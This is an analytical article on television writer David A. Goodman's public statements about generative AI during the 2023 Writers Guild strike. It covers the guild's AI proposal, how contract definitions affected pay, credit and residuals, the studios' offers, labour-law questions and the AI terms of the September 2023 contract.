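# David A. Goodman's public statements on generative AI during the 2023 writers' strike

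## Goodman's role and the guild's AI proposal

David A. Goodman is an American television writer and producer who helped lead the Hollywood writers' strike of 2023. He joined the Writers Guild of America (WGA) in 1988, when he became a staff writer on *The Golden Girls*, and later worked as an executive producer of *Family Guy* and *The Orville*. WGA West's *WGA Negotiating Committee Co-chairs Chris Keyser and David A. Goodman Named* (2024) lists his eight years on the board, two as vice-president and four, from 2017 to 2021, as president of the guild's western branch. In November 2022 the guild named him and Chris Keyser co-chairs of the committee that would negotiate its next contract.

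The guild is two allied unions, West and East, with about 11,500 film and television writers as members. It bargains with all the big employers at once through the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers (AMPTP), which represents more than 350 companies, including Disney, Netflix and Amazon. Those figures come from Brookings' *Hollywood writers went on strike to protect their livelihoods from generative AI* (2024), for which Goodman gave an interview. Every three years the two sides negotiate a Minimum Basic Agreement (MBA), which sets minimum fees and the rules for credit and for residuals, the payments writers receive when a film or programme runs again. The 2020 agreement expired on 1 May 2023, and the writers were on strike from 2 May to 27 September.

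### The text of the proposal

On 1 May the WGA (2023) issued a two-page sheet listing its proposals beside the studios' answers. Most entries concern pay, staffing and streaming. The proposal on artificial intelligence comes last among the open disputes and is one sentence long. Under it, AI "can't write or rewrite literary material", the term in the guild's contract (the MBA) for the stories, treatments and scripts that writers produce. AI output also can't serve as source material, meaning the earlier work on which a script draws, and nobody may use material covered by the MBA to train AI. The studios rejected the whole proposal and offered annual meetings about technology. Goodman co-chaired the committee behind the proposal, but the wording is the guild's rather than a statement of his own.

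Early press reports described a milder proposal. After the opening session on 20 March, Variety reported that the guild would allow AI in scriptwriting so long as writers kept their credit and residuals. According to the passage reproduced in Slashdot's *The Writers Guild of America Would Allow AI In Scriptwriting*, a studio executive could give a writer an AI script to polish, and the writer would still count as the first writer on the project. *Writers Guild of America proposal to allow AI in script writing* (Geisinger, 2023) called this a surprise to anyone who had expected a ban. On 22 March the WGA replied with stricter terms in a seven-part Twitter thread. Studios could not assign AI-generated material for a writer to adapt, and software could not generate covered work. A studio could still show a writer AI text, much as it might point to a Wikipedia article.

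These are different rules. If AI text merely fails to count as literary or source material, a studio can hand over as much of it as it likes, provided it pays for a full script. If the studio may not assign AI text, the practice stops. The thread and the May sheet both read like prohibitions. Yet the screenwriter John August, who sat on the negotiating committee, described the proposal on 19 May as a matter of what the two contract terms cover. Neither the thread nor the sheet reproduces the clause itself, so it remains unclear which version the studios had in front of them. (The September contract took the definitional route, according to WGA West's *Know Your Rights*.)

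The training ban appears in neither Variety's report nor the March thread, so the guild either added it in April or had not yet publicised it. August (2023), in *My history with AI*, explained the worry as the "Nora Ephron Problem", in which a studio could feed that screenwriter's scripts into a system and get a "new" one in her voice. Guild writers do not own the copyright in scripts they write for hire, so they could not refuse permission as owners. A contract term would give them a say in whether their scripts were used for training.

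### How two definitions decide pay and credit

Article 1 of the WGA's *Theatrical and Television Basic Agreement* (2020) defines a writer as "a person" whom a company employs to write literary material, and excludes any "corporate or impersonal purveyor" of it. ChatGPT was therefore unlikely to qualify as a writer even before the guild proposed anything. Its output could still count as literary material, because the definition lists types of document (stories, treatments, screenplays, dialogue, outlines and so on) and doesn't mention who or what produced them. In WGA East's *Screen Credits Manual*, the rulebook for film credits, source material includes published novels and plays and other assigned material "written outside of the Guild's jurisdiction", a description that a chatbot's story fits fairly well.

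Suppose a studio generates a story with AI and gives it to a screenwriter as the basis for a film. Under Article 13 of the WGA agreement, a writer on a minimum flat deal earns an extra payment unless the company "in good faith furnishes" a novel, play, treatment or story to work from. In the contract's last year, that payment was $20,312 for a film costing $5 million or more. If the AI story counted as a furnished story, the studio would save that money. A guild arbitration committee would have heard any dispute over whether it counted. Television minimums are also lower when the writer doesn't supply the story. For a half-hour network prime-time episode, the WGA's *Schedule of Minimums* (2021) lists $28,403 for story and teleplay together and $20,370 for the teleplay alone.

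Source material also affects a writer's credit. "Written by" combines "Story by" and "Screenplay by", and the guild does not grant it where there is source material of a story nature. A screenwriter working from such material would instead receive "Screenplay by". The credits manual also allows a "Screen Story by" credit for a writer who takes only a springboard from the source and builds a substantially new story, but only through arbitration. The first writer of an original screenplay, by contrast, is guaranteed at least a share of the story credit.

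A film writer's residuals depend on the writing credit they receive. When a film goes to television or streaming, its credited writers receive 1.2% of the distributor's gross receipts from that reuse. According to Variety, a "Written by" credit earns the whole residual and a "Screenplay by" credit earns 75% of it. On $10 million of receipts, "Written by" would earn $120,000 and "Screenplay by" would earn $90,000.

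The MBA also lets writers keep certain rights in original material, called separated rights, even though the company owns the copyright. A writer who adapts someone else's story generally has none. Among other things, these rights determine who gets the "Based on Characters Created by" credit on a film sequel. If no writer holds them, that credit may go to the author of the source material, but with an AI story it is hard to say who that would be.

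Under the guild's proposal, AI text would not count as an assigned story or as source material. A writer given AI text to work from would therefore be due the higher fee and could again receive "Written by" credit, along with the residuals and separated rights that come with it. According to the WGA thread, AI text also could not be used as evidence in credit decisions, which matters because guild arbiters decide on written material alone.

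Variety's reading of the proposal fits awkwardly with the credits manual, which calls for "a true and accurate statement of authorship". On that reading, a writer could adapt a chatbot's short story and take full credit for the story as well. The guild replied in the thread that software creates nothing and only regurgitates what people have fed it, that its output cannot be copyrighted, and that it cannot sign a certificate of authorship. The copyright point is the useful one, since a studio also wants a human author whose work it can own, but it does not make the human the author of a plot that software generated. The stricter version of the proposal avoids the problem because it would not let the studio assign the story.

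### What a rewrite would have cost the writer

Writers worried most that a studio would use AI to generate a whole draft and hire a writer only to rewrite it. The guild's minimum fees for films in the contract's final year, 2 May 2022 to 1 May 2023, show how much pay was at stake.

| Work | Film costing $5 million or more | Cheaper film |
|---|---|---|
| Original screenplay with treatment | $152,461 | $81,220 |
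| Screenplay with treatment, from assigned material | $132,149 | $71,061 |
| Rewrite | $40,622 | $26,646 |
| Polish | $20,312 | $13,332 |

On the more expensive film, the writer would earn $40,622 instead of $152,461, a loss of $111,839. The rewrite fee is about 27% of the full fee, which matches the "just over one-quarter" that Brookings gives. On a cheaper film, the share is closer to a third. Brookings also gives a top minimum of just over $160,000, which is about 5% too high for the period when the guild made its proposal. The report appeared in April 2024, so it probably uses the new contract's rates.

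The comparison slightly favors the guild's case because it sets the rewrite against the best-paid job on the schedule. The minimum for an original screenplay without a treatment was $111,694, so a writer paid for the rewrite instead would lose $71,072.

A studio might point out that rewriting is less work than writing and that the MBA has always set a lower fee for it. But usually another writer has already been paid the larger fee for the first draft. When AI produces the draft, no writer receives that fee, and if the draft is bad, the writer who fixes it may do most of the work of a new script for only the rewrite fee.

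A writer who rewrote an AI draft could also lose credit, and therefore residuals. If arbiters treated the draft as source material, the screenplay would no longer be original, and the rewriter would need to have contributed more than 33% of the final script to earn a screenplay credit. If they treated it as an earlier writer's original screenplay, the threshold would be 50%.

It is uncertain whether this would have worked for a studio under the 2020 contract, since nobody had written its definitions with chatbots in mind. Established screenwriters also earn well above the minimums. Minimums matter more in television, where Brookings reports that half of writers had recently been working at minimum, up from a third in the 2013–14 season. The example was plausible to the studios too, which used an AI screenplay handed over for rewriting to illustrate their own offer of 11 August, as 404 Media's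 *Disney and Netflix Concede AI Is Not a Person or a Writer* records.

### When AI entered the talks

In his interview with Brookings after the strike, Goodman said the guild's leadership realised in "the late winter and early spring" of 2023, during the negotiation process, that it would have to deal with AI in this contract and not a later one. ChatGPT had come out at the end of November 2022. Goodman recalled that writers tried it casually and were impressed, and then some began to ask whether a better version could produce scripts good enough to film and cut writers out. "Suddenly it went from nobody talking about it to everyone talking about it," he said. He thought it hardly mattered whether that could happen soon, because people could imagine it and the technology's makers were promising that the next generation would be far better.

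Brookings itself states that at the end of 2022 generative AI "was not even on the list" of the guild's priorities, though a few board members were vocal about it.

August remembers an earlier start, in June 2022, when a data scientist he knew told him about a project to write a screenplay with an early OpenAI model. August was alarmed because the people behind it were working with a producer who had signed the guild's contract, and he wanted to know who the writer of record would be. By early July he was talking to guild staff about how the existing definitions would apply to such a script. A board committee of the western branch then studied the question and recommended a proposal. It came up in November as an addition to the pattern of demands, the list of aims that members approve before bargaining. Some on the negotiating committee wondered whether it was too early.

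A third version comes from a panel at the ATX television festival in Austin in June 2023, a month into the strike. Beau Willimon, a former president of WGA East, said there that AI had not initially been in the pattern of demands, according to /Film's *Why The WGA Won't Budge On The Issue Of Robots Writing Screenplays*. Greg Iwinski, who sat on the negotiating committee for WGA East, added that members had insisted at meeting after meeting that the guild raise it.

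TheWrap's *Writers Guild Presents Pattern of Demands for Studio Contract to Members* reproduces the list, which includes the line "Regulate use of material produced using artificial intelligence or similar technologies". Members had until 7 March to vote on it and talks opened on 20 March, so AI was a formal demand before bargaining began. This rules out reading Goodman or Willimon as saying that the subject first came up during the talks. Brookings wrongly dates the proposal to May, which is the date of the summary sheet.

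The evidence for 2022 is thinner. August's account is specific, and he wrote it within a year of the events, but it is one person's recollection. He also disclosed that he was an early investor in an AI writing company. Still, his word "addition" suggests that an early draft of the list may have had no AI item and that the committee added one over the winter. That would reconcile the accounts, since Willimon's "initially" would be accurate and Brookings' statement about priorities at the end of 2022 would be roughly accurate.

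Goodman's account of the timing is most plausible as a description of when AI became urgent. In February, AI was a single line near the bottom of a list, which is consistent with the leadership not yet thinking it would matter much in this round. His emphasis on the members also has some support. WGA West notes that he and Keyser were gathering members' views through surveys and meetings in the weeks before the talks, and Iwinski says the pressure came from those surveys and meetings.

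## The studios' offer of annual meetings on technology

The talks that opened on 20 March lasted six weeks. In April the studios gave the guild three versions of a full contract offer, and the last, dated 30 April, ran to 41 pages and covered every item under negotiation, according to a timeline the AMPTP issued in September. The studios rejected the guild's AI terms and proposed annual meetings to discuss advances in technology. Goodman's committee voted unanimously to reject the whole package, as the WGA (2023) told members when it called the strike on 1 May. The guild published its AI proposal and the studios' response side by side the same day.

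The same night, Goodman said that the companies "really weren't interested in making a deal" and that the outcome was their decision, not the guild's (The Hollywood Reporter, *Writers Strike*, 2023). He was talking about the negotiation as a whole and did not mention AI.

The studios treated the AI proposal slightly better than much of the guild's list. According to the WGA sheet, they rejected seven other proposals, including minimum staffing for writers' rooms and residuals based on viewership, without making a counter-offer. In response to one other proposal, a guaranteed second paid step for lower-paid screenwriters, they offered meetings to educate executives about unpaid work.

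August wrote later in May that the studios had refused to make any counteroffer on AI. The guild's own sheet lists their offer of annual meetings, but he understandably didn't count it. The meetings committed the studios to nothing, and about three would have taken place under a three-year contract before the guild could bargain again. "We can't spend three years stalling with committees," he wrote.

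### The studios' reasons

The studios explained their position on 4 May in AMPTP's *Read the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producer Positions* (2023). They wrote that AI "raises hard, important creative and legal questions for everyone". For example, they said writers wanted to use the technology without changing how the guild determines credits, which was complicated because nobody can copyright AI material. They said the subject needed "a lot more discussion", which they had committed to. They added that the existing contract already defined a writer as a person, so AI-generated material could not earn a writing credit.

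The point about the definition is correct, but denying a chatbot screen credit doesn't settle the guild's main worry, which is whether the person who rewrites its draft gets the full fee or the much smaller rewrite fee.

The copyright argument can also support the guild. Adam Conover, a writer and television host on the negotiating committee, said on a podcast excerpted by The Ringer that he had expected an easy agreement, partly because the copyright status of AI-generated material was unclear. If a studio may not be able to own an AI-generated script, it gives up little by promising not to use one.

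The May statement doesn't mention that the technology was new. August, who negotiated for the writers, reported that the studios gave this reason during negotiations and said they were "not inclined to limit their ability to use" the technology in the future. He told the US Copyright Office the same thing at a public session that month, and said it was the most the studios had offered as an explanation. His account is a partisan's report of a private conversation.

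### Whether the studios had to bargain over AI

Brookings states too broadly that the studios had a legal right to refuse because federal labour law treats technology as a "managerial prerogative" outside compulsory bargaining.

The National Labor Relations Act requires employers and unions to bargain over wages, hours and other conditions of employment. Lawyers call these mandatory subjects, according to the law firm Fisher Phillips's note on the 2023 strikes. Either side may decline to discuss a permissive subject. According to *Future Script* (2025), an advice article for employers in The National Law Review, a decision to introduce new technology is generally permissive but can become mandatory when it reduces the workforce.

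Two Supreme Court decisions bear on whether studios must bargain over their use of AI. In *Fibreboard* (1964), the court held that a company had to bargain before replacing its unionised maintenance workers with a contractor, because the work stayed the same and the company wanted cheaper labour. In *First National Maintenance* (1981), it held that a company did not have to bargain over closing part of its business. A studio that used AI to get the same scripts for less money would resemble the employer in *Fibreboard*. If it used AI to make a new kind of product, it would have a stronger argument that it did not have to bargain. *Securing Workers’ Futures* (2024), a comment in the American University Law Review, argues that replacing union members with AI is a form of subcontracting and that employers should have to bargain over it. In 2023 the National Labor Relations Board, which applies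 the National Labor Relations Act, had not ruled on job losses caused by AI.

The guild's proposal also covered several issues. One was whether a writer who turns an AI draft into a finished screenplay gets the rewrite fee or the full fee. That is a question about wages, and it is hard to see how a studio could call it a permissive subject of bargaining. A ban on AI-written scripts is closer to a management decision. A ban on training AI with scripts the studios already own is probably even further from being a mandatory subject, although writers could reply that the trained system would compete with them for work.

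The act requires the parties to bargain in good faith, but not to agree. The studios could therefore have lawfully rejected the entire proposal, including the parts about pay, as long as they had first bargained honestly over those parts. Brookings may well be right that the studios broke no law, but not because of any general exemption for technology.

### The offer of 11 August

According to Brookings, the studios "refused to come to the table to discuss AI" for months. They weren't negotiating with the writers on any other subject either. The WGA's *Negotiations Update* (2023) of 22 August describes 102 days of silence from the start of the strike.

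AI was one of the first subjects on which the studios gave way when contact resumed. Carol Lombardini, the president of the AMPTP, met guild negotiators on 4 August and told them that the studios were willing to talk about it. The studios would not discuss preserving writers' rooms or residuals tied to a show's success, according to the WGA's *Negotiations Update* (2023) of that date. A week later they presented a 69-page offer.

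The AMPTP (2023) published a summary on 22 August. On AI, the studios confirmed that a generative system is not a person and so not a writer, and that its output is not literary material. If a studio gave a writer unpublished AI text to work from, the following terms would apply:

- The writer would receive the fee for work with no assigned material. For a film, that meant the full screenplay fee instead of the rewrite fee, and for television the rate for story and teleplay together.
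- The AI text would not count as source material when the guild decided the writer's credit, and it would not cost the writer separated rights.
- The studio would have to tell the writer that AI had produced the text.

The studios also accepted a guild proposal that no company could require a writer to use AI.

This met most of what the guild had asked for on pay and credit. The studios said that a writer would now do better with an AI script than with one bought from a British writer who worked outside the guild's contract. That is true, but the studio has already paid the British writer for a first draft.

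Two days after the summary came out, WGA's *Negotiations Update 8-24-23* (2023) acknowledged "real discussions" and movement on AI, but told members that the terms were still not good enough. For example, it said the studios still refused any rule on using writers' work to train AI to write new material for films. The published summary does not mention training, which leaves a third of the guild's May proposal unanswered.

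The August terms had other gaps that the letter doesn't mention. The protections covered only AI text that nobody had "previously published or exploited", so a studio might have been able to publish a chatbot's story as a cheap e-book and then hire a screenwriter to adapt it at the lower rate. Studios could also still generate drafts and hand them to writers. The terms made this more expensive but didn't forbid it, although the guild had said in March that it wanted to stop the practice.

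The two sides then disagreed about who was delaying the talks. According to the AMPTP's timeline, the guild sent a revised AI proposal on 16 August and the studios responded the next day. The AMPTP said in September that the sides were close on AI and that the guild had not replied to a request to identify "any remaining holes". The WGA told members in *Negotiations Update 9-8-23* (2023) that the companies had not changed their 11 August offer.

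Neither version is quite convincing. The guild's version leaves out the AI revision of 17 August, though the committee may have thought it too minor to count. The AMPTP's version is doubtful because the guild had publicly named training as a gap on 24 August.

### How Goodman understood the refusal

Goodman's view of the annual-meetings offer is recorded only secondhand, in a Brookings report whose author interviewed him after the strike. The report paraphrases him as saying that the guild's leaders at first assumed AI was not yet an immediate risk to writers' careers, but wanted guardrails in the contract for the future. It then states, without attributing the statement to Goodman, that this perception shifted when the studios rejected the proposal and countered with meetings. The author also judges that the refusal sent "a worrying signal" about the studios' near-term intentions and may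 have been "a strategic misstep".

Goodman commented on a draft of the report, so he probably didn't think the passage was seriously wrong. But he never mentions the studios' reply in Brookings' *Five Hollywood writers discuss AI's impact on their careers* (2024), where he talks about AI at length in his own words. He attributes the alarm to ChatGPT and to its makers' promises about the next version.

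Others involved in the guild's AI work support the claim that attitudes changed. John Lopez, who helped with the guild's AI working group, recalls in *Reflections on the WGA Strike, AI and Where We Go from Here* that he worried AI would be dropped from the negotiations in favor of bigger issues. Conover's interview with The Ringer is better evidence than later recollections because it dates from the first day of the strike. He said the guild had gone in "a bit worried" and wanting to take precautions, and had expected the studios to reply that they weren't going to use AI this way anyway. He called their flat rejection "a red alert for writers".

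OpenAI's release of GPT-4 in March was also a cause. August wrote that the much more capable model had made it clear that the guild could not wait another three years. The release and the studios' refusal came within weeks of each other, and Goodman is not known to have distinguished their effects.

The best evidence, a remark that August reported from the room, suggests that the studios refused because they wanted to keep their options open, not because they had the plan that the writers saw behind the refusal. August had every reason to publicise a plan to replace writers if he had heard one, but he reported an unwillingness to accept limits, which he called "ominous".

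The studios had also rejected seven other proposals without offering even a meeting, so their refusal on AI is weak evidence of their view of AI in particular. Offering talks instead of rules is also a common employer tactic. The National Law Review article suggests that companies consider a committee on future AI developments and stresses their need to stay flexible. Conover himself thought the software of the time was "completely incapable" of helping to produce a usable script.

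The August offer fits this reading, up to a point. The studios gave up the chance to save money by having writers fix AI drafts, which they would have been reluctant to do if that had been their aim. But they did so only after three months of a strike, and they did not concede on AI training, where the long-term value of the technology may lie. Companies as different as Netflix and Disney also probably did not share a single intention. According to the WGA letter of 8 September, for each guild demand, at least one executive at an older studio had privately said that the company could accommodate it. The AMPTP denied that its members were split.

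The writers' alarm was reasonable even if no studio had plans in May 2023 to use AI drafts. Under the May offer, studios could have started using them at any time in the next three years, on terms the contract did not settle, and the guild would have had no new contract talks until 2026.

Goodman spoke directly about the August offer after the strike ended. In TheWrap's *WGA's Chris Keyser and David Goodman*, the interviewer asked how much the members' public rejection of the offer had affected the studios. Goodman answered that the studios had not been ready to make a deal. He said they believed they did not have to go beyond that offer and hoped to use it as "a cudgel" to split the guild's leaders from its members.

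The remark was about the whole package, which included a 13% pay rise over three years, staffing terms and streaming data as well as AI. Keyser answered the interview's question about AI. When TheWrap asked Goodman what first showed him that the studios had changed their approach by September, he singled out streaming.

The studios bypassed the guild's leaders and appealed directly to its members. According to the WGA letter of 24 August, the studios told the guild at the end of a meeting on 22 August that they would take their offer to the members through the media, and they released the summary 20 minutes later. In it they advertised "landmark protections" on AI, so AI was part of the appeal even though Goodman didn't single it out.

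Goodman interpreted the release as an attempt to divide the guild. His committee had made the same charge on the night of the release, when it accused the companies of betting "that we will turn on each other". Lombardini said in the AMPTP release that the priority was to end the strike. The two explanations could both be true, because studios that believed their offer was generous would have wanted members to see it and press their leaders to accept.

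## Goodman on scripts written by ChatGPT

Goodman gave at least five interviews during the strike and spoke on the picket lines, but almost all his known remarks on whether software could write a script came after it ended. He made them to Brookings between November 2023 and January 2024, after members had ratified a new contract, so they are poor evidence of what he argued in public that summer.

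### Interviews and picket lines, May to August 2023

On 13 May he appeared on Ralph Nader Radio Hour (2023), the consumer advocate's weekly programme, to explain why writers were on strike. He said the companies made billions from what writers created, while many writers couldn't pay their rent or afford to live in the cities where they had to work. He said a strike could succeed because America and the world "relies on this product that we create", since stories are a way for people to connect. Neither of the two passages the programme published in writing is about AI.

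Goodman gave two podcast interviews that came out on 17 May. Factually! with Adam Conover's *Why Writers Are On Strike with David A. Goodman and Danielle Sanchez-Witzel* (2023) is a 71-minute interview with him and his fellow negotiator Sanchez-Witzel. The Screenwriting Life interviewed him and Michele Mulroney, also of the negotiating committee, in Talkhouse's *Your WGA Strike Questions Answered By Negotiating Committee Members* (2023). At the end of the strike's third week, he talked to the journalist Matt Belloni for KCRW's *WGA strike week 3* (2023) about topics including union solidarity and studio cost-cutting. At some point he also left a picket line to record 20 minutes for Reduced Shakespeare Company's *Writers Guild Strike*. The company billed the strike as an "existential fight", but that doesn't show that AI came up, because in May the guild was using "existential" to describe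 the state of the whole profession.

On 5 June, the 35th day of the strike, the guild picketed and leafleted against Apple. It said its proposals would cost the company $17 million a year, against revenue of $400 billion. According to WGA's *Getting to the Core of a Fair Deal*, Goodman told the picket at CBS Television City that he had tried to work out the percentage, but the number was too big for his iPhone's calculator. The cost is about 0.004% of revenue. "We asked for Tim Cook's pocket change, and they said no," he said. He also agreed with Keyser that the deal the directors' union had reached with the studios that weekend did not change the writers' position. The guild's report of his speech does not mention AI.

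So Goodman's written remarks from May and June are about money, but they are too few to show that he thought AI unimportant. Other people spoke for the guild about AI. August mentioned in May that he had done "a lot of work (and press)" for the AI proposal. The WGA's index of strike communications (2023) records that Meredith Stiehm, president of the western branch, talked to the Senate about AI in September. It also lists three videos in which a co-chair addressed members during the strike, all made by Keyser. Goodman's video came out on 11 October, two days after the guild announced the ratification vote.

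Members brought AI up themselves. Picketing outside Paramount in May, the comedy writer Miranda Berman told a reporter that if the companies took writers' jobs, "they'll take everybody else's jobs, too" (Iowa Public Radio, 2023). By September, the Associated Press was describing AI as a lesser demand that had grown into the strike's rallying cry (Fortune, 2023). Goodman later recalled the subject taking hold quickly, which is consistent with that account.

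### What he told Brookings after the strike

Goodman told Brookings that the technology could at some point generate "what are seemingly original scripts", and that in the long term he did not think there were "any limits to what it might be able to do". He said he had always relied on companies needing writers, and that if they stopped needing them, he and every writer who came after him would be out of a job. "As soon as the companies can get rid of writers ..." he said. Apologising in advance for sounding mushy, he added that something would then be lost, because good writing has a soul that a computer's work would lack. Brookings edited its interviews for clarity and brevity, so the wording may be tidier than what Goodman said aloud.

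He was frank about where some of the fear came from. His mother, a social worker in New York, raised him alone and with little money. Television bought him a house in Los Angeles, and residual cheques helped his family through the gaps between jobs. He said the idea of a machine that replaces most writers, if not all of them, fed "a natural insecurity that I already have" that somebody would stop him doing this for a living. That is a reason to look at the argument apart from the feeling behind it. It has three premises:

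- The technology will keep improving, and nobody can say where it will stop.
- The companies exist to maximise profit, so they will drop writers when software can do the work.
- Writers have jobs, and the power to bargain over them, because the companies need what they write.

Goodman told Brookings that writers have jobs because they are needed. In the Nader interview, he linked that need to bargaining power to explain why the strike would work. If all three premises hold, most writers eventually lose their work and their means to resist at about the same time. Goodman did not say when any of this might happen.

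### How good the scripts would have to be

Goodman said he saw no limit because his own imagination was limited, and he knew from experience that things he can't imagine can still happen. That is a good reason not to rule something out, but it doesn't justify expecting it. He based that expectation on the promises of ChatGPT's makers, who had a product to promote. That spring, Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, suggested that viewers might use AI to rewrite the ending of *Game of Thrones* and put themselves in it. "That is what entertainment will look like," he said, as the Associated Press reported in Fortune (2023).

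Many writers thought the scripts were bad, and some expected them to stay bad. Goodman's colleague Conover told Rolling Stone UK that AI writing was "a fad that's going to disappear in a year and a half". The writer Jonterri Gadson said in the same Associated Press report that AI could not do what writers do. Meredith Broussard told LAist (2023) that ChatGPT's prose was boring. Raphael Bob-Waksberg, who created *BoJack Horseman*, told Brookings that AI-generated art "isn't very good", and Brookings called AI scripts "rudimentary" as late as April 2024.

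They were mostly right about 2023. Conover's forecast was wrong, since its year and a half ended around the end of 2024 and language models have become far more capable since he made it. Goodman declined to guess at a limit on what the software could do, and that position has held up better. It was also more generous to the software than the guild was in March 2023, when it dismissed AI output as regurgitation. By saying "seemingly", Goodman left room for the guild's view while conceding that a studio might not care about the difference.

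The sceptics still wanted contract terms on AI because companies might use it however well or badly it wrote. Gadson doubted that executives would recognise what AI couldn't do, and Broussard thought they might see it as a free writer. Conover expected the companies to try to exploit the technology anyway. Leah Folta, a television story editor, told Brookings that she stopped worrying about whether AI was as good as a person once she realised that companies might use it just to pay people less.

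Goodman was also imagining the most extreme outcome, in which writers disappear from the process. Other writers in the same series feared an outcome that would require much less capable software. Danny Tolli, a co-executive producer, thought a studio that generated its own stories might want writers for two weeks or a couple of days instead of 20 weeks. He called this "the Uber-fication of Hollywood". He also expected it to destroy the way junior writers learn to run a show, leaving showrunners as the only working writers. Software could do that damage without being able to write a finished script, so there was a stronger case for worrying in 2023 than the one Goodman made.

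Research from the time weakly supports this view. Brookings estimated that writers and authors were 100% "exposed" to generative AI, meaning that it could save at least half the time on every task they do. That figure does not predict how many of them will keep their jobs. Brookings also cites a 2023 experiment by Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser, who found that AI improved the work of less creative writers but had no measurable effect on the work of the most creative ones. If AI helps amateurs write more like professionals, the professionals become easier to replace, even though AI alone can't match them.

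### Whether profit would lead studios to drop writers

A company that maximises profit may still pay more for a better script, because the script is a small part of a film's budget. In early 2023 the guild's minimum for an original screenplay with a treatment was about 3% of the budget of a $5 million film and 0.15% of a $100 million one. Established writers charge more, but a studio that used a worse script to save money would still be taking a large risk with the film for a small saving. For features, then, "as soon as they can" probably means when the software is about as good as the writer, which is well after it can write a full-length script.

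Television is different because studios pay groups of writers by the week. Brookings puts the weekly minimum for the most junior writer at $4,362. Cutting a room from twelve writers to four would save about $35,000 a week, or roughly $700,000 over 20 weeks, even if everyone who left earned only the minimum. Studios had already begun to do this without AI. Rooms of a dozen writers were common in the broadcast era, but some streaming shows now used "mini-rooms" of three or four. Seasons also shrank. *Seinfeld* ran to 22 episodes a year and gave its writers more than 40 weeks of work, while *Bridgerton* has eight episodes a season. Written By, the guild's magazine, says studios in this period piled more work onto fewer writers. The magazine is partisan, but these numbers support its account and are the best evidence that Goodman was right about the companies' motives.

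Goodman told Brookings that the film business had been lucky, because work that connects with an audience also "makes companies a lot of money". If that is still true, even a greedy studio has a strong financial reason to keep hiring good writers, so his prediction depends on that changing.

It is also hard to reconcile with what he said about the soul in good writing. If audiences notice when that soul is missing, AI scripts will lose money, the technology has a limit after all, and writers will keep their jobs. Goodman's fears are consistent with each other only if audiences don't notice or don't much mind, because then the companies could replace writers without losing money, and the culture would suffer.

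Bob-Waksberg described a version of that case in which viewers do notice. He worried that AI work would become close enough to the real thing, and cheap enough, to flood the market until studios could no longer afford to pay people for better work. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo use the term "so-so technology" for technology that eliminates jobs without much improving the product. This seems the more likely danger, since it requires only that a worse script be sufficiently cheaper, and television has long aired cheap programmes that few people think are good.

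### The copyright objection

Some of the writers' allies thought the law would protect writers whatever the software could do. Studios make money from what they own, and Brookings quotes the US Copyright Office's view that copyright covers only "the product of human creativity", so a studio that wants to own its script needs a human author. Brookings counts this shared interest among the reasons the writers did well in 2023, and notes that workers in customer service or finance have no equivalent. Goodman does not mention copyright in his account.

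The objection is a good one against a film that no person has written, but it does much less to protect the writers' room, because the rule requires only one human author. A studio could meet that requirement by paying a single writer to rework a machine's draft, and the other eleven writers in a room of twelve would be out of work. The studio would own what that writer contributed, though the copyright protection might be thin if the changes were small.

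Some projects also need new copyright less than others. Brookings imagines a studio training a model on the scripts of a long-running procedural such as *Law and Order* and generating the next episode. The studio already owns the characters and earlier episodes, so a rival who copied the new one would probably infringe those rights. A cheap serial that earns its money within weeks may not need much protection either. Excluding AI also doesn't necessarily help the writer working with it. The Associated Press pointed out in Fortune (2023) that the studios' refusal to give writing credit for AI material might leave nobody with the credit when a writer and a program "collaborate".

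### Bargaining power while writers are needed

The strike supports Goodman's claim that writers have power because companies need them, but that need was not the only source of their power. Actors went on strike in July and stopped much of the production that had continued during the writers' strike. An August Gallup poll found that the public favored the writers by 72% to 19%. Brookings lists the actors' strike and public support among the reasons for the outcome, and neither depends on whether AI can write scripts.

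Still, the outcome of a strike depends on which side can wait longer. One studio executive told the press anonymously that the plan was to let this one drag on until writers began "losing their apartments". The plan failed partly because the studios ran short of things to release. A studio with passable software-written drafts to shoot would lose less with each month of a strike, and so could hold out longer. Software would therefore start to weaken writers' leverage well before it could replace any of them in normal times.

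Bob-Waksberg told Brookings that if writers said "It's us or the machines", the studios would choose the writers, because they knew the machines weren't yet good enough. It was therefore the time to force terms into the contract, without waiting to persuade the companies that AI scripts were a mistake. Goodman's premises support the same conclusion, and also imply that each later negotiation will be harder.

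### AI scriptwriting by 2026

The studios have not done what Goodman predicted, at least so far. Before the guild's 2026 negotiations, its representatives told The Hollywood Reporter that the protections of 2023 had held and that "the studios are not trying to replace us with AI", according to The A.V. Club's *The WGA wants residuals for writers whose work is fed into AI*. The representatives had some reason to praise a deal they had helped to make, but they were about to ask for more on AI and would have gained from sounding alarmed, so their statement deserves some weight. It doesn't refute Goodman, because he said companies would drop writers when they could, and the contract had by then removed much of the saving. Writers elsewhere are gloomier. In September the British screenwriter Jack Thorne called on colleagues to fight "the destruction of our profession", in a speech published in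 Woodley's *Writers are facing our moment of enclosure* (2026). His warning was a campaigner's and doesn't measure how many writers have lost work.

AI has made more headway at the low-budget end of the business. *AI-AI-GO!* (Myers, 2026) quotes a Deadline report from December on Screenburn, a program that asks a writer about character, story and format, then lays out a story arc and scores where a script is likely to lose viewers. More than 600 writers and five makers of microdramas, short formulaic serials with a cliffhanger every couple of minutes, had used it in testing. The founders said that a well-known streaming showrunner was also using it, but would not name them. These are the company's own figures, and they describe writers using a tool, not studios replacing writers. Myers, a screenwriter for 40 years, thinks the whole idea is worthless because formulas are not stories and audiences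 can tell. He agrees with Goodman about the companies' motives and has no doubt that executives would love to replace human writers.

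## The September contract and Goodman's account of it

The guild and the studios settled in late September 2023. Their new contract ran from 25 September 2023 to 1 May 2026. The WGA (2023) published the full agreement, which sets out its AI terms in a new section, Article 72. Most of the article deals with generative AI such as ChatGPT and Midjourney, but the rule that AI is not a writer also covers the "traditional AI" used in visual effects. Much of the article repeats the studios' August offer.

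### The guild's three demands and what became of them

In May the guild had demanded that AI not write or rewrite literary material. The September contract met this demand by defining AI as not a writer, because it is not a person, so the text it produces is not literary material. The definition also applies to every earlier contract, which removes the doubt about how a chatbot's script would have counted under the 2020 contract.

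The agreement does not ban the use of AI to write or rewrite literary material, although WGA East's *Summary of the 2023 WGA MBA* can be read as saying it does, because it keeps the wording of the guild's demand, "AI can't write or rewrite literary material". In one of the agreement's examples, a studio uses AI to generate a whole screenplay and instructs a writer to rewrite it, which the guild had said in March it wanted to stop.

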